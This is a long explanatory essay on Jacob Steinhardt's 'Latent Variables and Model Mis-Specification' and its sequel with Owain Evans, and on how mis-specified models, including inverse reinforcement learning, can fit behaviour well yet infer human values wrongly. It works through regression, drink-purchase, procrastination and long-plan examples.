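# Jacob Steinhardt's "Latent Variables and Model Mis-specification" and the inference of human values

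## What does the essay ask, and why was it written?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in his January 2017 essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a statistical model can predict observed data very well and still be wrong about its unobserved variables. Human values are one such variable, so an AI system that predicts what people do may still be wrong about what they want.

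Suppose a colleague eats in the office canteen every day. A model in which she loves the food will predict her lunches perfectly, and so will one in which she dislikes it but has no time to go anywhere else. We can't tell from her lunches alone which model is right, but if it's the second, a caterer who relied on the first to plan her birthday dinner would get the menu badly wrong.

Steinhardt posted the essay on a personal blog on 10 January 2017 and followed it on 7 February with a sequel, written with Owain Evans, on inferring preferences from behaviour. Steinhardt was then a graduate student at Stanford and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, with Amodei, Olah and colleagues. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* page, Steinhardt is now an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley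 and chief executive of Transluce, an AI research lab. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, listed the essay among new safety writing in its *February 2017 Newsletter*. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Berkeley, reposted the essay on 7 November 2018 and the sequel on 9 November on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, as parts of Shah's sequence of posts called *Value Learning*.

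### Two ways home

Maya walks home from the station along the main road or through the park. Over many evenings, she takes the park four times in five. A statistical model is a formula that gives a probability to each thing an observer might see, in this case each route. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, and fitting the model means choosing them so that the probabilities match the record as closely as possible. The formula may also contain a number for how much more Maya enjoys the park than the road. That number is a latent variable, which an observer can't see and has to infer from the routes she takes.

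People who study learning agents describe Maya using a policy and a reward function. Her policy specifies what she does, or with what probability, in each state (a situation she can be in). At the station exit, for example, she takes the park with probability 0.8. Her reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much she values it, and is the usual formal stand-in for values. Some writers prefer the term "utility function", but the difference doesn't matter here. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer the reward function from observed behaviour.

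An observer cannot determine Maya's reward function from the record of her walks without a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function gives rise to behaviour. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the most common models are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, in which the agent balances reward against keeping its choices varied. If the observer assumes that Maya is optimal, she should always take the better route, so if she sometimes takes each of two routes, the observer must conclude that she values them equally.

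Boltzmann rationality leaves room for error. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but mistakes occur at random. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write it as

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Maya's choice has only one step, so Q is simply the reward of the route. She takes the park four times as often as the road, which means that the exponential of the difference in reward is 4, and the park is worth ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more to her than the road.

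Suppose the park takes fifteen minutes and the road takes ten, but Maya believes the road takes twenty-five. She may care only about getting home early. An observer whose model of her behaviour includes this false belief can work that out and tell her the road is faster. But an observer who assumes she knows the true times and errs only at random will conclude from the same walks that she is fond of the park, and will keep sending her through it.

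### When the hidden quantity is the point

Machine learning does very well when the thing to predict is in the data, as with labels on photographs of dogs and cats. Steinhardt's essay is about problems where it isn't, and he gives three examples. A scientist often cares less about predicting the next measurement than about what the measurements imply for a theory. An economist wants to predict the effects of a government policy, but usually has no data from a world where it was enacted. An engineer may want a self-driving car to learn a value function (a formal account of someone's preferences, in effect a reward function) because a satisfactory one is hard to write by hand. The engineer can record what an expert driver does, but the recording doesn't show what the driver was trying to achieve or how much each aim mattered.

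The theory, the effect of the measure and the value function can all be treated as latent variables in the model that makes the predictions. Steinhardt argues that a model can predict the observed data well and still get these unobserved variables wrong, especially when it is mis-specified, which means roughly that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

Steinhardt gives safety as his motive, calling the inference of latent variables "a potentially important sub-problem for building AI systems that behave safely". The link is most direct for value learning, where any error in the inferred value function directly affects what the system does. He also mentions a second use, checking that the concepts an AI system has learned match the ones its designers had in mind. The essay is also partly meant to promote a research direction he calls counterfactual reasoning,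 which means making good predictions across many situations that could arise, beyond the one the data came from.

### The essay's place in the *Value Learning* sequence

Shah used the essay for a narrower purpose. It is the fourth of six posts in the first part of the sequence, and it serves that purpose only because the earlier posts rule out some easier options.

The proposal under examination is ambitious value learning, which Shah describes in *What is ambitious value learning?* as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. Much work on IRL aims at imitation, and a system that imitates people can at best match them. Ambitious value learning seeks a function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable system could use it to improve the world for them more than they could themselves. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and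 unlimited data on what a person would do in any simulated situation, including situations where the person has fake memories of a previous life. One reader objected that people with different life histories would end up with different values, in which case even these data would not reveal a single function. Shah suggested starting the simulations from the person as they are today, with their real memories, but added that anyone who holds the objection in its general form has good reason to think the whole framework doomed.

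Exceeding human performance is a requirement here. Shah gives an economic reason in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*: if safe methods cannot do better than people, somebody will probably use unsafe methods that can. To do better, a system has to depart from what people do, and it has to know where. A perfect copy of Maya's policy would keep going through the park four evenings in five. To improve on it, a system must know whether she wanted the park or had misjudged the road.

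Paul Christiano had isolated this difficulty in 2015 as the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computation and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered even this version wide open, because the model of human error determines which parts of the behaviour a system should keep and which it should discard, and predicting behaviour more accurately does not help make that choice.

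Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a system cannot learn a person's errors and values together from the same data without further assumptions. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, bias and confusion. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation would teach the observer nothing new. The task is to split π into a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

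The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Maya's walks are therefore compatible with her loving parks, hating parks or loving stamp collecting, provided that her planner returns the same policy in each case, which is to walk through the park four times in five.

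A planner that ignores its input is implausible enough that one might hope to exclude it as a technicality, but the next case is harder to dismiss. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. Somebody who maximises R and somebody who minimises −R behave identically in every situation, so an observer who picks the wrong description will try to give the person the opposite of what they want. Shah and colleagues point out that watching more tasks does not remove the ambiguity, even if the observer assumes that the person plans in the same way across all of them.

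The standard response to a result of this kind is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But a few extra lines of code turn π into an absurd pair, such as a planner that picks the largest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their negation.

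This part of the paper has some weaknesses. The proofs require a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with examples such as the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and the shift is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The result about negated values does not depend on that conjecture.

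One commenter on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the third in Shah's sequence, was not very worried by this. The commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich that morning, when they could equally have injured themselves, and thought this was enough to rule out the reversed reward function. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that there are a great many of them, and that giving enough examples to leave only the right one amounts to writing that function out by hand.

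Another problem is that the sandwich counts as evidence against a wish to be stabbed only if people tend to do what they want, which is already an assumption about the planner. It is a very good assumption, and people who rely on it understand one another fairly well every day. The theorem allows many such assumptions (Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions") to be true, but it means that they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, and that observing more of the behaviour may never reveal a mistaken one.

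So something about human error has to be specified by hand, and the natural fallback is a specific model of it, for example that people discount the future too steeply or underestimate how long things take. In his note at the head of Steinhardt's essay, Shah asks, "Perhaps we could hardcode a specific model of human biases?" He accepts that such a model, though incomplete and inaccurate, would do better than assuming that people are optimal, and that its designers could repair it as they noticed failures. But it would also be mis-specified, in Steinhardt's terms, and Shah reposted the essay to explain "why model mis-specification is worse than it may seem at first glance".

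Shah and colleagues give an example of the harm a mis-specified model could do. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. If the hand-written model of human error includes only an excessive preference for short-term rewards, a system using it would probably infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then try to help by deleting the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

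This application is Shah's. Steinhardt's essay does not discuss cognitive biases, and it appeared eleven months before the impossibility result. Its argument covers any wrong assumption linking what a model predicts to what it leaves unobserved. The sequel with Evans makes clear that a wrong theory of human error is one of several such cases. Shah still left open the possibility that value learning could succeed. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* accepts that any specific model of human mistakes would be wrong, but says the outcome may still be good "as long as the mistake model is not too misspecified". Shah did not specify how much misspecification would be acceptable.

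## Why can a model that predicts well be wrong about what it cannot observe?

Steinhardt begins with regression, a simpler case than human values. A regression model assigns a probability to each possible outcome y, given an input x. Suppose y is whether a person gets cancer and x is a list of facts about them, including whether they have smoked. The model's parameters, written θ, include a number for the effect of smoking. An insurer may only need good predictions of who will get cancer, but a researcher who asks whether smoking causes cancer needs that number to be right.

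The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that maximises

log p_θ(y₁ | x₁) + log p_θ(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p_θ(yₙ | xₙ).

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so a higher total means better predictions. "Model" here means the whole family of distributions you get by varying θ. Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some value of θ gives the true distribution of outcomes, and mis-specified if no value does. If the model is well-specified and some technical conditions hold, the θ that maximises the sum approaches the true θ as the data grow.

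A mis-specified model has no true θ, but its estimate usually still converges as data accumulate, so convergence does not reveal the problem. *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of Stanford lecture notes, shows that the estimate converges to the distribution in the model family with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse that distribution predicts, on average, than the true one would, but only for data of the kind already collected. The meaning of such a model's parameters is still unclear, and *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, lists it among things to understand better.

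### A straight line through a curve

The essay uses a straight line fitted to part of a parabola to illustrate the problem. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with no noise, and the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The least-squares line is y = x − 1/6. It fits these data well, with an error of at most 1/6, and accounts for 94% of the variation in y. But at x = 3 it predicts 2.83, while the true value is 9.

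Somebody with data between 2 and 3 would get the line y = 5x − 37/6, whose errors on that range are exactly the same size as the earlier line's errors on its own range. The slopes of 1 and 5 each describe one stretch of the curve, which has no single slope as a whole.

With a million more points between 0 and 1, the estimated slope would still be 1, but with less uncertainty. Mis-specification differs in this way from overfitting, in which a model is too complex for the amount of data and fits the noise. More data corrects overfitting, and an analyst can usually detect it by testing the model on held-back data. The line would pass that test because the held-back points also lie between 0 and 1.

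*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) shows how easily an analyst can make the same mistake. It describes a hypothetical industry where income rises with education along the same curve for women and men, but the two groups have different amounts of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes and may conclude that employers reward women's and men's education differently. If the relationship were a straight line, the slopes would agree. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to define a fitted quantity as well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

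Steinhardt also gives a weaker example, that margarine consumption correlates well with the divorce rate though neither need cause the other. Rafael Harth objected in the comments that this looks like a coincidence, and hence like ordinary overfitting. He is right about this example. Nobody expects margarine consumption to predict next year's divorces, so it is a poor illustration of a model that predicts well.

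In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe a comparison of two kidney stone treatments. A keyhole operation succeeded for 83% of 350 patients, and open surgery succeeded for 78% of another 350. But open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The keyhole operation had the higher overall success rate because doctors gave it mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to recover with either treatment. The overall comparison would stay misleading even with more patients if doctors kept choosing treatments the same way. If all 700 patients had the same operation and the success rates for each stone size held, the keyhole operation would succeed for about 78% of them and open surgery for about 83%.

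Harth also argued that these problems can't count against choosing θ for its accuracy, because no choice of θ could solve them. The premise is true in the parabola example, where Steinhardt himself says that no line will extrapolate well. But accuracy on one set of data doesn't show that the whole family of lines is unsuitable, so it is fair to object to using accuracy as the only standard.

### When the hidden variable is real

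The slope of a parabola may be meaningless, but a person presumably has preferences, whatever a statistician assumes about them. Steinhardt examines whether a model that fits the data well enough would find them. He uses what economists call a structural equation model, in which the input x affects the output y through an unobserved variable z. For example, a shopper's circumstances (x) influence a utility function (z), which leads to a purchase (y). In machine translation, x and y are sentences in two languages, and z is the alignment between their words.

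The model is a joint distribution p_θ(y, z | x). Summing over all possible values of z gives

p_θ(y | x) = Σ_z p_θ(y, z | x),

which economists call the reduced form. It is an ordinary regression, and it is all that a shopkeeper needs to predict sales under familiar conditions. People use the structural model when they want z itself.

The obvious approach is to fit the reduced form to the observed purchases by maximum likelihood, which gives a value θ₀. The analyst then imputes z from the fitted model, using p_θ₀(z | x, y) for a shopper whose purchase is on record and p_θ₀(z | x) for a new one. If the model is well-specified for both z and y, this gives the right distribution over z in the limit of infinite data.

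If the model is mis-specified, the imputed z may differ from the true value of z, even if z has one. Steinhardt calls the hope that the two match "a notational sleight of hand", since naming a variable "the utility function" does not make it the shopper's utility function. The shopper may not even have preferences that a utility function can represent.

His example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the temperature, although people prefer cold drinks on warm days. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how large the error can be. Let g be the extra utility of a cold drink over a hot one, and let the probability of buying the cold one be

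1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

This is the logit model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Suppose g is +2 on warm days and −2 on cold days, and 80% of days are warm. Cold drinks then make up 88% of sales on warm days, 12% on cold days and 73% overall.

The analyst has a long list of sales, one per day, without dates or temperatures, and fits a model with a single fixed g. The best fit is g = 0.99, which reproduces the 73% share of cold drinks exactly. But this value is wrong every day, understating the preference for cold drinks by half on warm days and having the wrong sign on cold days. If the owner used the model to stock a new café in a town where only 20% of days are warm, it would again predict 73% cold drinks, but the true share would be 27%.

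The estimate of 0.99 is also lower than the average of the true gaps, which is 1.2. Steinhardt lists this among the likely distortions. When the model cannot explain some of the variation in choices, it can move the utilities closer together, which attributes more of the choices to chance. A more flexible model might instead become more uncertain about z, as if customers had different tastes, when in fact they all change their minds with the weather. The model may also attribute the effect of temperature to another variable that happens to track it. If the café runs a discount every summer, the analyst may conclude that discounts make people want cold drinks, and the owner may try one in January. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all these effects in practice.

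Steinhardt concedes that drinks may seem a silly example and offers timber auctions as a more important one with the same structure. A seller who wants to change the auction rules needs to predict how bidders would behave under the new ones. That depends on what the timber is worth to them, but the seller sees only bids made under the old rules. If winners pay what they bid, for instance, bidders have a reason to bid less than the timber is worth to them, so the seller needs a theory of bidding to infer their valuations. A wrong theory can fit the old bids and still lead to wrong predictions about the new auction. Auction models are also more complex than the drinks model, which leaves more room for error.

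### Would a better learner, or better data, solve this?

Roger Dearnaley commented that any AI system able to learn human values would have to be able to do scientific research. If such a system had fitted a straight line to plainly parabolic data, it would try other curves until it found a model that appeared well-specified.

This is a good answer for the parabola, because a learner that fits y = a + bx + cx² recovers the true curve from either range of data. In the drinks case, however, the single fixed g already fits the undated list perfectly, so there is no misfit to prompt a search. A good researcher might still think of the weather and look up the temperatures. That is the best version of Dearnaley's reply, and it works whenever somebody can measure the missing variable.

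Amodei and colleagues point out that a learner can be mis-specified even if its model family contains every Turing machine, meaning every possible computer program. With a finite amount of data, it can only choose among programs up to a certain length, and the one that describes nature may be longer. Berk and colleagues also warn that trying many variables and transformations on a fixed amount of data can produce overfitted models and invalidate the statistical tests that follow.

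Adhyyan Narang attributed the problem to the data, arguing that even a well-specified model can predict well and then fail under changed conditions if it has too little data. Narang cited a toy example in which small adversarial changes to the inputs make such a model fail. On this view, a model can get latent variables wrong in two ways. It can have too little data, which can harm any model, or it can have plenty of data that isn't rich enough to identify the latent variable, which Narang thought could happen only if the model is mis-specified.

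Narang is right that mis-specification is not the only cause of wrong latent variables. Data can also fail to identify a quantity when the model is exactly right. If every drink on the list cost £2, no number of sales would show how customers respond to price. That response is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would not single out one value. For the line through the parabola, unlimited data do single out one slope, but it is useless outside the range of the data. Richer data would not fix this, since every straight line misses the curve by at least 1.125 somewhere between x = 0 and x = 3.

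The undated sales list shows how a mis-specified model can hide the limits of the data. A wider model, in which g may differ between two kinds of day, would be well-specified. The analyst still couldn't tell from the list whether g is 0.99 every day or switches between +2 and −2, because both give a 73% share, but would at least know that the question was open. Assuming a single g gives the analyst a precise answer that the data can't support.

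The remedies also differ. A mis-specified model needs a better family of models. A model that is not identifiable needs more varied data or an outside assumption, and sometimes no data about choices is enough. Some ambiguities are harmless, such as adding 10 to the utility of every drink, which changes no purchase. Reversing both a person's values and their planner, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, also leaves behaviour unchanged, but the inferred values are then the opposite of the person's own.

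### Prediction in many possible worlds

Steinhardt's remedy, counterfactual reasoning, keeps prediction as the standard but requires a good value of θ to predict well across many counterfactual distributions. For a causal question, these distributions must include the situation after somebody intervenes. The fixed g for drinks fails when the tests include a week of cold weather, while a model that includes the temperature passes.

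The standard is useful partly because it gives meaning to parameters in models that are not strictly true. A commenter, Chantiel, doubted that anyone could build a well-specified model of human behaviour, which might require simulating every neuron. But Chantiel also pointed out that someone who knows only Newtonian physics can still meaningfully say that gravity at the Earth's surface is 9.8 metres per second squared. By Steinhardt's criterion, that number is good because it predicts the fall of very different objects in very different places, whereas the slope of 1 for the parabola does not predict well across such varied cases.

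The guarantee is weaker for a latent variable. Steinhardt accepts that the criterion does not force z to match reality, but it does require the model to be right about any aspect of z that could be measured in one of the counterfactual worlds. The model must therefore be right about any part of a person's utility function that would change what they do in one of those worlds. The criterion does not cover preferences that never show in behaviour, such as those of a smoker who would smoke in every counterfactual world. The guarantee also depends on the model linking utility to action correctly, since a model with both the planner and the values reversed would pass every behavioural test.

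The larger difficulty is practical. Steinhardt admits that it is "less clear how to actually train models to optimize counterfactual performance", because we usually don't observe the counterfactuals. He presents the criterion as a goal, calls for benchmarks that test it, and offers to help pay for them.

Researchers can create some of the missing situations. Bottou and colleagues say that randomly assigning patients to treatments is arguably the only correct way to deal with influences nobody has thought of, though the equivalent experiments on a search engine's advertisements are expensive and typically take a couple of months each. Amodei and colleagues suggest training on several distributions, in the hope that a model that does well on all of them will do well on a new one. This had worked for one of these researchers in speech recognition. Neither method provides data from situations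 that nobody can create.

Ilya Shpitser of Johns Hopkins University made the most pointed criticism of the remedy. Steinhardt had mentioned that some people define causation as robust statistical correlation. Shpitser replied that they are wrong, because siblings' eye colours are stably correlated and neither causes the other. The example refutes that definition if "robust" means only that the correlation persists. It is a weaker objection to Steinhardt's criterion, which includes interventions. If one sibling put on coloured contact lenses, a model that treated the correlation as causal would wrongly predict a change in the other's eye colour.

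*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) later supported Steinhardt here. It proves that any agent that stays close to optimal performance under a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise. If the agent performs optimally, the causal model is exact. The criterion therefore leads to causal knowledge only for an agent that already meets it over a wide range of changes, and the theorem does not show how to reach that level of performance.

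Shpitser also wrote, "I don't know how counterfactuals get you around model misspecification." Predicting a counterfactual requires a model, which can itself be mis-specified. This seems right. If the café owner has never seen a cold day, the criterion requires the model to predict one well but provides no way to check whether it does. Shpitser recommended estimators that combine several models and stay accurate even if some are wrong, for example when only one of two models is right.

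Economists need counterfactual predictions to advise on policy, and they have to rely on assumptions to make them. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* (2025) identifies one such assumption in standard models of consumer demand, that the relationship between counterfactual outcomes is identical in every market. The paper calls this assumption strong but necessary for predicting what would happen in a particular market. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2023) try to measure how much predictions depend on assumptions about latent variables. They let the distribution of those variables vary within a neighbourhood of the assumed one, keep the rest of the model fixed, and calculate the highest and lowest counterfactual predictions that result. A wide range means that the prediction comes largely from the assumed distribution. A narrow range is reassuring only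 if the true distribution lies inside the neighbourhood and the rest of the model is right.

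## What goes wrong when values are inferred from behaviour?

In their sequel, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans apply the first essay's argument to IRL. They consider IRL a promising way to learn human values, but say its pitfalls are easy to overlook when the model is mis-specified.

An IRL problem starts with a description of the person's surroundings: the states they can be in, the actions open to them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The data are a record of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). Bayes' rule then gives

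P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R).

P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the reward function R seemed before anyone looked at the data. Each of the other factors is the behavioural model's probability that someone with reward function R would do what this person did.

Suppose Maya walks home on ten evenings and goes through the park on eight of them. The park route takes fifteen minutes and the road takes ten, but she believes the road takes twenty-five. Perhaps she likes the park enough to choose it 80% of the time. Or perhaps she only wants to get home quickly, and each minute of walking lowers her utility by 0.14. An observer who uses Boltzmann rationality and assumes she knows the true times will calculate that, if she only wanted to get home quickly, she would choose the park just a third of the time. If the observer considered the two explanations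 equally likely at first, the ten walks will shift the odds to about 99 to 1 in favour of her liking the park. But if the observer's model includes her false belief, she would choose the park 80% of the time under both explanations, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss three things an observer can get wrong about a person: their actions, information and long-term plans. They expect there are others.

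### What counts as an action

An observer can be wrong about what a person is able to do. If the observer doesn't know that a man's bad knee keeps him off the stairs, the observer may conclude that he loves lifts.

It can also be hard to tell what somebody did. IRL is attractive partly because it could learn from any record of human behaviour, including Facebook logs, YouTube videos, history books and novels. When an expert parks a car, instruments can record the car's position and the driver's use of the controls, and a simulator can supply the transition probabilities. A video of two pilots flying a plane includes none of this information. Each frame shows only part of the situation, the video may skip forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the co-pilot. Somebody has to extract the states and actions from the video before IRL can begin.

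Suppose someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex. It isn't obvious that we can infer anything about his values from the blow. Philosophers or neuroscientists might look for an answer in the mental processes that came before it. But if the designers use an off-the-shelf program to label actions, they have already accepted its assumptions about those processes. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the IRL algorithm can't learn better ones, because its data don't show how rewards lead to actions in the pilot's mind. Better video recognition would help with the nudge and the nod, but even a perfect recording of the blow wouldn't show whether to count it as a choice.

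Computer logs avoid much of this, since a company can store what was on the screen and every click. However, they leave out people who rarely use computers and contain little about preferences for physical activities. Designers could also skip reward functions and train a system to copy what people do, but they would still have to identify the actions and then adapt them to a machine with different tasks and abilities. For example, records of how people drove in the 1930s are hard to turn into a policy for a self-driving car.

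### Ignorance and delay

If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that people know everything relevant would naturally conclude that the person wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

An observer can deal with the closed café by adding beliefs about opening hours to the model, but forgetting is harder to add. If a person keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them, an IRL system that sees only the key-presses might infer that resetting passwords is their goal. The standard models of people with limited information don't capture this well, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

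The sequel's most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has an immediate utility of −1 (w = −1), or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, less a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. If she misses the deadline, she gets no reward. The observer knows these utilities and has to infer R, which measures how much she cares about finishing. Alice waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

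A fully rational Alice would work on the first day or never, since she gains nothing by waiting. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on her choices with two behavioural models. In the "Optimal" model, she makes the best choice apart from random noise of unknown size. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a payoff d days away gets 1/(1 + kd) of its full weight, where k is unknown.

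After Alice has waited six days, the Optimal model implies with great confidence that R is smaller than the cost of the work, so she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it on the last day, the estimate of R jumps back to roughly its starting value. A rational person would never begin on day nine, so this model can fit the whole sequence only if Alice's choices are very noisy, and very noisy choices reveal little about R. The Possibly Discounting model never strongly implies that she doesn't care. A longer deadline would widen the gap between the models.

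Alice can care about the paper and still put it off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose R is 2.5, k is 1, the tiny cost of delay is ignored, and the reward arrives the day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth more, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, because she discounts the effort as well as the reward. So each day she decides to work the next day, without foreseeing that she will put it off again. On day nine she can't postpone any longer, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing.

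Evans had already helped to build models of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). They infer preferences, false beliefs and discounting together from short sequences of moves. In one test, an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought it did.

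Adding discounting doesn't guarantee a well-specified model, since Alice may just have been waiting for a quiet day. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) studied people whose payoff from doing a task varies randomly from day to day. Present bias means giving extra weight to the present, so someone with a bias parameter β of 0.8 counts every future payoff at 80% of its value. Heidhues and Strack prove that for any record in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, and any value of β the observer assumes, some distribution of payoffs explains the record exactly. Their result applies to people who foresee their own bias either perfectly or not at all.

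One example is a parking fine due within thirty days. A person with no present bias and a present-biased person with β = 0.8 pay on almost the same schedule, and their probabilities of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point. But the median disutility of paying is about 2.7 units for the unbiased person and 1.6 for the biased one. An observer who is wrong about the bias will therefore be wrong about how much the person dislikes the task, which is part of what IRL is supposed to infer.

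Another of their examples is close to Steinhardt's argument in the first essay. An analyst studies someone with no present bias (β = 1) and knows the mean and spread of the payoffs, but has to guess the shape of their distribution, which is uniform. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the best estimate of β is about 0.82, and the model still fits the data almost perfectly. With an extreme value distribution, another common choice, the estimate is below 0.6.

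Richer records of delay may not help much. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) worked through numerical examples with several deadlines and a further penalty for missing each one. Present bias was still nearly impossible to separate from how burdensome the task was, and they suspect that forgetting would also be hard to identify in practice. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) studied 173 students who had a semester to complete at least seven hours of psychology experiments. They simulated ordinary discounting, steeper discounting of effort than of reward, and waiting for interesting studies, and concluded that procrastination plausibly has several causes. Some of the students said they had waited for studies that interested them.

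The Alice example shows convincingly that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about someone's values. It gives less reason to think that designers could fix the problem by adding known biases to the model. For example, if Alice was waiting for a quiet day, an assistant that treated her as a procrastinator might pester her to start on her busiest day.

### Ninety-nine boring days

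Plans that take months are harder to infer, partly because companies have many more short snapshots of different people than long records of one person. Economists call the snapshots repeated cross-sections and the long records panel data, and know that it is difficult to learn about individuals from repeated cross-sections. Suppose polls of different voters show Hillary Clinton's support rising by two points after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her from Trump, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Similarly, two people who do different things on the same day may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan.

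Facebook and Google follow individuals for years, but mostly online. Their records may show a student reading course notes and Wikipedia every evening, but are less likely to show the exam or internship the reading was for. In a note on the repost, Shah points out that short-term data would not be a problem for someone who had the person's entire policy, which is what ambitious value learning assumes. The objection about short-term data is therefore practical, but it applies to any system that learns from the data actually available.

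Even when a record of behaviour is complete, the wrong explanation may fit it better. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but Steinhardt and Evans note that small errors in its account of the plan could reduce its accuracy to below 99%.

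The same thing can happen under the log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what happened. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the sequel. A model that gives "boring task" a probability of 99% every day scores

99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.60.

Most of this loss, 4.61, comes from day 100. A model that represents the goal and assigns probability q to the right action each day scores 100 × ln q, which is higher than the first model's −5.60 only if q is above about 94.6%. It scores −3.05 at 97% and −6.19 at 94%. A longer plan raises the probability it needs. If the goal came on day 1,000 and the first model assigned 99.9% to "boring task" each day, the second model would need to average about 99.2% to score higher.

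One might object that real behaviour contains much more detail. Suppose the boring task is revision and the record shows which of four chapters the student revises each day. The first model, in which she just enjoys revising, has no basis for favouring any chapter, so it gives each a probability of one quarter. A model that uses the exam syllabus to give the chapter she actually revises a probability of one half would gain about 69 points over the first model in 99 days, far more than the differences above.

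Steinhardt and Evans call this kind of objection reasonable, but think the history of language modelling should make people cautious. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Yet in 2017, as they saw it, the models that best predicted the next word essentially treated text as a chain. Models with built-in trees predicted worse, or at least nobody seemed to have adopted them. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that trees help only with rare sentences, where related words are far apart or phrases are nested inside one another.

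Later language modelling has only partly supported them. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, normally have no built-in trees either. But Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles and concluded that these models learn a good deal of syntax just from predicting text. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, found that adding trees improved the prediction of single sentences. But their strictest tree model, which could use earlier sentences only through summaries built from the trees, predicted whole documents substantially worse than a model with no trees.

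A good enough predictor of human behaviour might likewise learn about people's goals without anyone building them in, but its predictive score wouldn't show whether it had. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) reports that models with very similar predictive scores differed dramatically on tests of syntax. Checking by looking inside the model may not be easy either. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) extracted syntactic features from the internal activations of 32 models and found that these features did not predict how well the models handled syntax.

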